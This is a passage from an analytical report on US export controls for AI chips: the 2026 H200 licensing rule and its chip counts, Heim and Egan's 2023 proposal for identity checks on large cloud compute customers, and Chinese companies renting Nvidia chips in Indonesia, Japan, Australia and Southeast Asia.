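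This is much more precise on paper than the 2022 rule, but it relies on the Chinese buyer to do the screening, and the United States has few ways to check. American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data centre in China. Tang and Tran add that buyers can redirect chips after import and hide the real user behind shell companies. An American cloud provider that broke a similar promise would risk fines and prosecution in its own country, whereas BIS's main sanction against Tencent would be to refuse its next order.

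### Licensed, shipped and accepted

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. BIS rarely discloses such figures. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, called the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of the 2018 export control law. The table shows these records alongside press reports of what happened to the chips.

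| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Exporters asked to ship, December 2025 to May 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| BIS approved in the same period | 879,868 |
| Reported in storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s |
| Reported to have reached several Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each |

The approvals cover both Nvidia and AMD chips. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this raised doubts that the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

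That criticism needs two qualifications. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reported that the Pentagon added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. The H200 rule also uses the export regulations' definition of a military end user, so being on the Pentagon's list does not automatically disqualify a buyer.

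Other evidence supports McGuire's doubts. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that Nvidia asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts to help with its sales. The Commerce Department replied that the January rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants, and Nvidia said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

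Few of the approved chips reached their buyers. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China had begun to require import approval. James reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries, but that most of the chips the United States allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)).

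On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October. Kress did not explain the decision, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which also includes the reports of chips in storage and of deliveries to internet companies.

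These figures are hard to reconcile. If an H200 sells for about $25,000, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 of them. That is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each, but 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of those chips as sales, or the report may overstate their number.

US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so any chips stored there have already been exported under the licence. BIS can still suspend new shipments quickly. For example, it can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, which halts case-by-case review for the exporters that use it until they find another. But BIS has no practical way to bring back chips from a Hong Kong warehouse, and China now mostly decides whether they go on to the mainland.

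### Who counts the chips

Under the H200 rule, the exporter reports how many chips it has shipped for use in the United States, and BIS checks the relevant figures by whatever methods it considers appropriate. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers and to cloud companies with data centres in several countries. If an American cloud company buys 100,000 H200s and installs 30,000 of them in Norway, only 70,000 should count, but Nvidia may not know this unless the customer tells it. The exporter also has little reason to look for mistakes, because every two chips wrongly counted as being for US use let it sell one more to China.

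The laboratory tests do not solve this problem because they confirm only the type of chip in a shipment, not how many chips the exporter has sold elsewhere.

A country allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule would have been harder to track, because Nvidia, AMD and their resellers would all have drawn on the same 790 million TPP without seeing each other's sales. Only BIS could have kept the total, and it would have had to decide what to count. Licences are easy to count but can greatly exceed purchases, as they did with the H200. If BIS had counted licences, a company could have used up its country's allocation with orders it never completed. Counting deliveries would have required reports from every exporter, and BIS would still have had to reserve part of the allocation for chips in transit.

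Neither count would include smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's central estimate amount to about two-thirds of the number that the H200 cap permits.

### When chips improve

The AI Diffusion Rule set its allocation in TPP so that the limit would not loosen as chips improved. Under the allocation of 790 million TPP, a country could have bought 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 B200s. If BIS had instead allowed 50,000 chips of any kind, a country that chose B200s would have received computing power equivalent to 114,000 H100s.

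TPP is still an imperfect unit, because it ignores memory and the links between chips. An H200 counts the same against an allocation as an H100, but has about 75% more memory and over 40% more memory bandwidth. A buyer with a fixed TPP allocation would therefore choose the chips with the best memory and links. Developers also learn to train equally good models with less computation, and no limit on hardware adjusts for that.

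A fixed allocation also becomes more restrictive over time relative to countries without a cap. Switzerland would have stayed at 50,000 H100s while companies in Germany could have bought as many new chips as they could afford. For supporters, this was part of the rule's purpose, since it would have kept the largest clusters in the favoured countries, but it also gave Swiss companies a reason to build in Germany.

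The H200 cap works differently because it compares sales of identical chips. It therefore hardly matters whether the cap is measured in TPP or in chips, as half the TPP is also half the chips. The two ceilings on TPP and memory speed keep better chips out, and they stay fixed until BIS changes them. The cap stops rising as American customers move to newer chips and stop buying H200s.

Linking the cap to American sales also removes the incentive to design a special chip for China. The cap is 50% of American sales, so a chip like the H800, with no sales in the United States, would have a cap of zero. A new chip that sold in the United States and stayed under both ceilings might qualify. The preamble limits the rule to chips already on sale in January 2026, but the operative text does not repeat that condition.

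### What a country cap means for a single user

The AI Diffusion Rule did not say how a country should share out its allocation. One company could have bought all 50,000 H100s. At 40% of full speed, these would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. If a hundred companies had bought 500 each, each would have needed 25 years to do the same work. The national total is the same in both cases, but only the single buyer could have trained a very large model.

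The H200 licences are more specific, because BIS approves a quantity for each named buyer. But a licence for 4,000 chips limits only how many BYD can buy. BYD could use more by renting capacity from Tencent, if Tencent had disclosed BYD as a remote user, or from a data centre in another country.

A purchase cap also doesn't limit how long anyone uses the chips. A Chinese internet company with 10,000 H200s can perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations every three months until the chips wear out. Tang and Tran expect that Chinese demand for American cloud services could fall if H200s become easy to buy in China, because owning chips can be cheaper than renting and leaves the user less exposed to changes in policy. Once a company switched to its own chips, nobody outside China could shut them off the way a cloud provider can end a customer's access.

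### The dispute over selling to China

BIS defends the H200 rule as a way to keep the United States ahead while its companies sell chips that are no longer the best available. It argues that the conditions will protect supplies for American customers and keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. Supporters also hope that Chinese developers who can buy American chips will keep writing software for them, which would slow the growth of Huawei and other Chinese rivals.

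Members of Congress from both parties were unconvinced. At a hearing in January 2026, witnesses doubted that China was about to overtake the United States in producing AI, but they all warned that wider access to American chips could greatly help its AI and military programmes (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026)). Mast said that China would probably win the AI race if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely. A week later his committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would require licences for such exports (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post arguing that it would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China (ArcaMax).

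Tang and Tran doubt that China can be kept dependent on American chips. They expect China to use the H200 temporarily while its own production grows, and cite reports that Chinese officials approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, in a 70:30 ratio. China's restrictions later in the year support their view. Tang and Tran also suggest that American screening conditions may strengthen China's preference for its own chips, because a government worried about espionage will not want its companies to send customer lists to Washington.

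China's reluctance can also be used to argue for the rule, though it is a weak basis for a security policy. If the Chinese government turns most of the chips away, the licences do less harm than critics feared, and the United States can show that it offered to trade. But China could approve the imports whenever its shortage became serious enough, and any chips already in Hong Kong could then reach the mainland quickly.

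Part of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about the goal. Tang and Tran note that the United States has not settled whether it wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. A cap set at half of American sales may help keep China behind the United States, but it cannot hold China below any particular level of capability, because the cap rises whenever American customers buy more of the same chips.

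## The 2023 proposal to govern rented compute by identity and volume

When BIS revised the chip rules in October 2023, it asked the public how to deal with customers who rent restricted chips from IaaS providers. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), submitted in response on 15 December, argued against banning these rentals. It proposed that providers verify the identity of the few customers who rent enough compute to train a leading AI model, and refuse that much compute to companies on the Entity List. Heim was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Egan was a master's student at Harvard, on leave from the Australian government.

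### What each control can still change after access begins

Heim and Egan compare sold chips with rented compute on four points.

| | Chips that have been sold | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Country | The exporter controls the first destination, but not resale | The provider can refuse customers by location or jurisdiction |
| User | The exporter can check only the first buyer | The provider can keep checking who its customer is |
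| Use | Nobody outside can monitor it | The provider knows the volume of use, which suggests the scale of the project |
| Later changes | None | The provider can reduce or stop access at any time |

The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets existing chip controls against a proposed rental scheme. In 2023, no US rule required cloud providers to verify their customers' identities. Heim and Egan also concede in footnotes that governments can punish illegal resale and that manufacturers might one day build controls into chips.

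Their point about later changes holds up best: the 2025 halt in H20 sales did not affect the chips already in China.

The point about use is weaker, because the volume of compute a customer rents is a poor guide to its purpose. A thousand H100s could train a chatbot or analyse police camera footage, and the bill would look the same. Heim and Egan want to keep American chips from helping China's armed forces, domestic surveillance and intelligence services, but some of their work needs little compute. They reply that the most capable AI models pose the largest risk and need the most compute, so a control based on volume can concentrate on them. Two months earlier, in a longer paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) acknowledged that their scheme would miss smaller specialised models, including some that could help design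 biological or chemical weapons.

### Checks above 10²⁶ operations

Heim and Egan took the scheme's single threshold, 10²⁶ operations, from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. They supported this threshold because it excluded every existing model but would probably include the next generation. Their longer paper had suggested starting lower, at the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

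A provider would have to run a KYC check on any customer whose use passed the threshold. BIS would also change the export rules to bar American providers from supplying compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List. For use below the threshold, providers would report every six months how much compute customers in each region had contracted.

These limits are much looser than the chip sale controls. A company on the Entity List needs a licence to buy even one H100, but under this scheme it could rent up to 10²⁶ operations, which would take a thousand H100s about eight years at 40% of full speed. Most customers, including Chinese companies not on the Entity List, would face scrutiny at the threshold but could rent any amount once they had passed the checks.

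Heim and Egan deliberately chose loose limits because they expected a ban to drive customers away from American providers, push China towards building its own capacity, and send demand to countries with fewer rules. They also thought the United States could wait to tighten the limits, because American developers would probably build the next generation of models first and Executive Order 14110 required them to report safety test results to the government. If the tests revealed a serious danger, BIS could extend the restriction to whole countries and providers could apply it at once.

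This plan depends on officials acting before a foreign customer has trained and downloaded a comparable model. After its question of October 2023, BIS took three years to issue a rule restricting remote access.

If the six-monthly reports showed a sharp rise in Chinese use below the threshold, developers might be splitting up large projects to avoid checks, or sending small jobs to American providers to free their own chips for training. If a company moves a chatbot from a thousand of its own chips to a thousand rented ones, it can use its own thousand for training, and the American provider sees only an ordinary chatbot. The reports might reveal this pattern, but the scheme would not stop it unless BIS tightened the rules.

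### Counting operations from the bill

The provider begins with the chip-hours on the customer's bill. At full speed, one H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. Multiplying this by the customer's chip-hours gives the largest number of operations the customer could have performed.

Heim and Egan calculate what a training run at the threshold would require. At 40% of full speed, about 48,000 H100s would need 60 days:

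48,000 chips × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The same run takes 48,000 × 1,440 hours, or 69 million chip-hours. At $5 per chip-hour, it costs about $350 million.

The provider would warn the customer at 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the customer reached 100% without completing the identity checks, the provider would end the customer's access. The timing of these steps depends heavily on whether the provider counts the operations a customer probably performed or the maximum it could have performed, as the table shows for a customer with 48,000 H100s.

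| Share of 10²⁶ operations | Provider's action | Day reached at 40% of full speed | Day reached at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | First warning | 30 | 12 |
| 80% | Second warning | 49 | 20 |
| 100% | Ends access unless checks are complete | 61 | 24 |

Counting the maximum is safer for the government. It also accounts for customers who train with 8-bit numbers, because real utilisation is usually well below half. But it includes customers who have performed less than half of 10²⁶ operations.

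Both methods can overstate the size of any one model. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total compute use may be two to four times what the final training run uses, because the developer also runs experiments. A customer that has reached the threshold may have trained several small models, or none. The provider should therefore treat the total as a reason to ask the customer for an explanation.

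Checks that began only at the threshold would come too late, because the customer would already have done enough computing to train a very large model. Egan and Heim's longer paper therefore proposes requiring providers to start the checks as a customer approaches the threshold. A provider would probably know about such a large customer even sooner. In 2023, renting more than about 512 AI chips usually meant negotiating with the provider's sales staff, and a customer wanting tens of thousands often needed a cluster built to order. An identity check would add little delay to a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

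The check resembles the one banks run on business clients. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and owners, compare them with government registries and sanctions lists, and ask what the compute was for. It would report customers that matched a high-risk profile. Warning signs include unclear funding, heavy data traffic to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need.

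Heim and Egan argue that costs would stay low because so few customers would reach the threshold. In 2023 fewer than a dozen developers trained models with close to 10²⁶ operations. Financial companies, by contrast, have to check every customer, and those in the United States and Canada spent an estimated $56.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

### Telling training from serving

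A company can also use 10²⁶ operations without training anything. Running a finished model to answer users' requests is called serving or inference, and a popular model may need more compute for this than for its training. Heim and Egan list several signals that would help a provider distinguish inference from training.

| Signal | Training a large model | Serving a model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | One large cluster with fast links | Small groups, which can be in different data centres |
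| Traffic between chips | Heavy, in regular bursts across the whole cluster | Mostly within each small group |
| Traffic to the outside | Little | Constant, to many internet addresses |
| Activity over a day | Steady, apart from unpredictable faults | Lower when most users are asleep |

These differences arise because the chips in a training run work on the same model and must keep combining their results. When a company serves a model, each small group of chips can hold its own copy and answer separate requests.

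Providers already have much of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a follow-up paper that draws on interviews with six compute providers, reports that they often collect such data to improve their services. Amazon's cloud business also detects customers who mine cryptocurrency against its terms, which Heim and Egan cite as evidence that providers can recognise a type of work without reading the customer's files.

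Tests of automatic classification have gone well under favourable conditions. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes one classifier that identified AI jobs across ten kinds of model with 95% accuracy, in a data set of more than 3,000 jobs. However, researchers generally ran the jobs in these tests themselves, on a narrow range of hardware, so accuracy could be lower with real customers. Even 95% accuracy might not be enough if few jobs are training runs that must be reported. Suppose a provider examines 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are such runs. If its classifier misjudges 5% of each kind, the provider will report nine or ten of the real training runs along with about 50 innocent jobs, so about five out of six reports will be wrong. Asking flagged customers for an explanation would remove many of these errors but take more work.

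Developers also use more compute for reinforcement learning than they did in 2023. In this kind of training, a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well. Generating the answers uses chips in much the same way as serving a model does, so a provider could mistake part of a training run for ordinary use. Customers can also disguise their work deliberately, although this probably makes it run more slowly, but they can do almost nothing to hide the number of chip-hours they are billed for.

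A provider normally cannot see the customer's code or data. Some providers also offer confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even from the company that owns the machine. A provider may therefore be able to tell that a customer is training a large model, but not whether the model will be used to design medicines or missiles. Executive Order 14110, for example, created special reporting duties for models trained mainly on biological sequences. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, providers could not have verified whether a customer's model met that description without looking at the data.

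Heim and Egan write that their scheme requires no sacrifice of privacy, which is true of chip-hours but less clearly true of some signals in their appendix, such as which small programs each chip is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that detailed technical records could reveal something about the customer's data. The paper suggests that confidential computing might eventually also help regulators, by letting customers prove certain facts about a training run without revealing the rest, but this needs more technical development.

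### Split workloads and hidden owners

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. A developer could evade a published compute threshold in the same way, by opening several accounts with one provider or spreading its work over several providers.

Splitting one training run across distant clusters is difficult because the chips must exchange results quickly. It is easier to split the run over time. A developer could train a model for 4 × 10²⁵ operations on one provider's cluster, copy the unfinished model to a second provider for another 4 × 10²⁵, and finish with the same amount at a third. The training would total 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but no provider would have seen enough use to issue even the 50% warning.

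Heim and Egan's main remedy is for providers to share information about customers near the threshold. Competitors that exchange customer lists may break antitrust law, so Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the others. They also ask the government to publish guidance on what providers may share. US antitrust authorities had already said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats.

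If providers compared only customers near the threshold, they would miss a developer who used 40% of the threshold amount with each of three providers. To catch such a developer, they would have to compare customers at a much lower level, perhaps 10% of the threshold, which means sharing information about many more companies. Alternatively, each provider could report its large customers to BIS, which would add up the totals. Heim and Egan favour such one-way reporting for the regional figures because it raises fewer antitrust problems, but those figures do not identify individual customers.

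Matching names also fails if the developer uses a different shell company with each provider. Heim and Egan would require customers to disclose their beneficial owners, usually defined as the people who ultimately own at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. If five investors held 20% each, none would meet the ownership test, and the provider would have to work out whether any of them had substantial control.

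Banks investigate their riskiest clients more thoroughly, sometimes by commissioning intelligence reports on the owners. Cloud providers could afford to do the same for a handful of customers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Egan and Heim add that officials should conduct spot checks and consider rewarding employees who report violations.

Providers also need a reason to check customers thoroughly, since doing so could mean losing a very large one. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, while regulators did not enforce them. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

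### Control by chip or by military use

Researchers at CNAS and CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had examined two other designs in a pair of articles. CNAS published the first, *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, in May 2023. One design would restrict users in China from renting chips they could not lawfully import. The other would restrict all cloud services, even those on ordinary chips, that support China's military, security or intelligence services.

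| | By chip | By military or intelligence use | By identity and volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted customers | Everyone in China | Military, security and intelligence users, and those working for them | Entity List companies above 10²⁶ operations |
| What the provider must know | Type of chip and customer's location | Customer's real purpose | Customer's owners and total use |
| What the control misses | Large numbers of less powerful chips | Military work by apparently civilian companies | Everything below the threshold |

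Controlling access by chip type is the simplest option to apply, because a provider always knows which chips it rents out. But it treats a student who rents one H100 for an afternoon the same as a company that rents 48,000. The researchers advised against it because they thought it was infeasible and could harm American companies.

Control by military use comes closest to what the US government says it wants to prevent, but it also requires the most difficult judgement because of China's military-civil fusion policy. Heim and Egan's scheme avoids part of this problem by measuring volume, but it still relies on the Entity List to identify the companies that BIS considers dangerous.

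The CSET and CNAS designs also had a narrow legal basis. Since BIS did not regard renting compute as an export, it could act only through its power over "US persons", who include American citizens anywhere, American companies and anyone located in the United States. Congress extended this power in December 2022 to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services, but BIS had not yet written rules to use the added power. In CSET's example, BIS could not restrict a French provider's service from a data centre in Indonesia if no US person took part in selling it. Foreign providers would therefore have a reason to keep US persons out of their sales teams.

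Heim and Egan's scheme has a similar gap because it covers only American providers. They warned that strict rules might lead these companies to transfer overseas data centres to foreign owners, though they expected data protection laws and the advantages of nearby data centres to slow such moves. They urged the United States to persuade allies to adopt matching rules. If persuasion failed, the United States could threaten to withhold chips, using its control over sales to support its control over remote access.

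Both articles concluded that restrictions on cloud services would probably fail until providers were required to identify their customers. Identity checks are therefore more a prerequisite for the other two designs than an alternative to them.

### From executive order to proposed rule

The US government began working on identity checks before anyone applied them to AI training. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to propose such checks for foreign IaaS customers. The checks were meant to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them.

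Executive Order 14110 also told the department to require a report whenever a foreign customer used an American provider to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own technical conditions, the order covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

On 29 January 2024 the department proposed a rule that combined the two orders, BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Providers would have had to verify all foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners, whatever the size of the account, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or fell out of use. If a provider knew that a foreign customer's project could result in a covered model, it would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run and the type of chip.

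The proposed rule differed from Egan and Heim's scheme. Its identity checks covered far more customers, including people with free trial accounts, while its reports on training did not in themselves restrict anyone. Egan and Heim had suggested light checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold, but the rule let each provider design its own procedures according to risk. It also left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later announcements.

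The rule did include a form of suspension. If the Commerce Department found that a foreign person or country was repeatedly involved in malicious cyber activity through American cloud services, it could prohibit or restrict the accounts concerned. The department would first have to investigate and consult other departments, and the decision would take effect 30 days after publication. A customer with 48,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in those 30 days.

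The proposed rule also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers. A Singaporean subsidiary of an American cloud company would not have had to verify a Chinese customer, although Chinese companies were already renting restricted chips in Southeast Asia.

Some critics doubted that the checks would work even within the United States. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but predicted that the measures would be ineffective (ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024)). In an earlier consultation, others had told the department that experienced hackers would evade identity checks and that foreign customers might move to foreign providers.

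President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the reports on AI training and for the safety-test results on which Heim and Egan had relied for early warning. Executive Order 13984 remained, so the department could still have adopted the identity checks. But in April 2026, two years after the consultation closed, Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, still listed the proposal as under consideration. BIS finally restricted remote access in November 2026 through licences for the chips in data centres, without counting customers' cumulative operations.

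### Whether 10²⁶ is still a useful threshold

Heim and Egan expected the compute used to train leading models to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace it would have grown 8- to 64-fold by December 2026, and leading models would have been well above the threshold.

The American AI developer Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Under the initial threshold in Executive Order 14110, an American provider would not have had to report a foreign customer's training run of that size.

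Algorithmic progress steadily weakens any fixed compute threshold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If that rate held from 2023 to 2026, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in December 2023 would have fallen as follows, assuming the same hardware and price as in Heim and Egan's example.

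| | Operations needed | H100s needed for 60 days | Cost at $5 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10²⁶ | 48,000 | $350 million |
| December 2024 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 8,000 | $58 million |
| December 2025 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 | $10 million |
| December 2026 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 220 | $1.6 million |

A single server with eight H100s can perform about as much computation as the last row shows in four years. The real rate of progress is uncertain and probably varies between tasks. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, a developer in December 2026 would need about 1,800 H100s for 60 days, which would cost $13 million.

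Egan and Heim anticipated this problem and recommended reviewing the threshold regularly. They thought better algorithms might require a lower threshold, while a society better prepared for the risks might tolerate a higher one. The right change depends on the government's aim. If it is worried about a particular capability, such as help with building biological weapons, it must lower the threshold as algorithms improve. By 2026 the threshold would cover many start-ups and universities, and the checks would no longer be cheap or limited to a few customers. If the government mainly wants to know who is building the most capable models, it can keep the threshold near the compute those models use, but smaller developers will then reach 2023 capabilities without being checked.

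The threshold's effect also depends on whether it applies to a model or to a customer. Executive Order 14110 counted the operations used to train one model, so a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ would have fallen below its limit. Heim and Egan proposed that providers add up all the operations a customer used. If the developer's experiments brought its total to between two and four times that of the final training run, or 1 × 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a provider that supplied all of them would still have had to check the developer's identity.

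## Chinese companies renting US chips in other countries

While the identity checks proposed in 2024 remained unfinished, Chinese companies rented large numbers of chips that they could not lawfully import. Journalists have traced two of these rentals in detail, one in Indonesia and one in Japan and Australia. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case because US officials suspect it of sending chips to China as well as renting them out.

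### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, at a data centre in Jakarta. According to PC Gamer's summary, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Silicon Valley server maker. Aivres put them into 32 racks and sold these for about $100 million to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, which gave INF Tech remote access.

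Inspur, a Chinese server maker, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 for alleged work on military supercomputers, but the listing did not cover Aivres, which could still buy from Nvidia.

Tom's Hardware reports that INF Tech was developing AI for finance and health, and that lawyers considered its arrangement with Indosat completely legal. Indosat acquired the chips, so the headquarters test did not apply to INF Tech, its Chinese customer.

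A B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s, so the cluster is equivalent to roughly 5,200 H100s. At 40% of full speed, it could perform about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year. Tan considers it large enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That seems to understate what the cluster could do. In about 18 months, INF Tech could perform 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took to train. This would be possible, though slow for a company competing with the leading developers.

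### Tencent's chips in Osaka and Sydney

Tencent's arrangement is several times larger. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Datasection, a cloud company in Tokyo, had won contracts worth more than $1.2 billion from one large customer, which people familiar with the deal identified as Tencent. According to the passage quoted by Wccftech, Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party and would use a "significant portion" of 15,000 Blackwell chips. Asianet Newsable reported that Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny the customer's name.

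Tan and others describe all 15,000 chips as B200s, but Datasection's purchases suggest a mixture of B200s and newer B300s. It bought 5,000 B200s for a site in Osaka. Lee and Chen report in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster* that the company ordered 10,000 B300s, in 1,250 servers, for Sydney.

According to MEXC, the contracts run for three years, with options to extend. It also reports that Datasection agreed to pay $272 million for the chips in Osaka, supported by a three-year customer contract worth $406 million. If that contract covers all 5,000 chips around the clock, the price is about $3.10 per chip-hour. The customer will pay about one and a half times the cost of the hardware without owning any of it at the end, although the rent also covers the building, electricity and staff.

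If a B300 does at least as much work as a B200, the 15,000 chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s. That is more than three times the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese internet companies had each reportedly received under American licences by November 2026. The Sydney site alone could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over four months, but it may have started late. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* reports that Datasection warned of delays there in April because materials and equipment had not arrived on time.

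Datasection said only that the chips would serve one of the world's largest cloud providers. Tencent could use them to train its own models, run those models for users, or rent the capacity out again. The chips were going to Japan and Australia. Both are close American allies, so controls based on a chip's destination were loosest there.

### Alibaba, ByteDance and the missing total

Much less is public about Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tan writes that both seem to have relied mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their most advanced models. According to MEXC, Alibaba leased some of its capacity from Megaspeed at many sites in the region.

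| | INF Tech | Tencent | Alibaba and ByteDance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Indosat | Datasection | Several data centre companies, including Megaspeed for Alibaba |
| Location | Jakarta | Osaka and Sydney | Southeast Asia |
| Number of chips | About 2,300 | Most of 15,000 | Not reported |
| Contract length | Not reported | Three years, with options to extend | Not reported; five to seven years is common for Chinese customers in the region |
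| Stated or reported use | AI for finance, health and science | Serving a large cloud provider | Training their latest language models |

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. The chips available to INF Tech and Tencent add up to about 39,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half the estimated capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. The real total is probably much higher, because this sum leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are among China's largest AI developers.

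It also leaves out smaller companies. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (China Money Network, 2026). *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, BIS began mapping how Chinese developers were legally renting chips overseas.

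### Megaspeed: what it bought

Megaspeed began in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese games company with state-backed investors, according to *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, World Trade Scanner's summary of a New York Times investigation. That November, its owner sold it to a Singaporean shell company. Four days later, Nvidia appointed it an official cloud partner, Thairath Online reports. Megaspeed held $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023.

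By November 2025 it had imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, about 800 times the cash it held two years earlier. The hardware contained 136,000 GPUs, and much of it came through Aivres, the company that supplied Indosat.

The reported amounts are hard to reconcile. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, also gives $4.6 billion, but as the value of one Malaysian Megaspeed affiliate's imports from Aivres in the year from December 2024. Megaspeed reportedly stopped buying in July 2025, partway through that year. The group may have imported more than the earlier reports counted, or the sources may have assigned the same shipments to different periods.

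### What US officials suspect, and what the companies answer

Press reports often mention two suspicions about Megaspeed together, but they differ legally. One is that it rented chips located in Malaysia and Indonesia to customers in China, which was generally lawful before November 2026. The other is that it physically sent chips to China, which would have required a licence.

Evidence for the second suspicion is mostly circumstantial. Tom's Hardware reports that when BIS inspected a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024, officials found servers that should have been running still sealed in shipping crates. They also noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its known data centres could hold, a gap Bloomberg later put at about 50,000. Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed told investors in 2024 that it had built its largest cluster "in a specific area", and that a Chinese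 company using the same branding was advertising jobs near Shanghai for work on restricted Nvidia chips.

Servers may also be in crates for an innocent reason, since data centres often open late, as Datasection's did. The gap of 50,000 chips is harder to explain by such delays, and the Financial Times's sources said that many of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with American inspections and hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Such a census could settle much of the dispute if outsiders could check the GPUs' serial numbers and locations.

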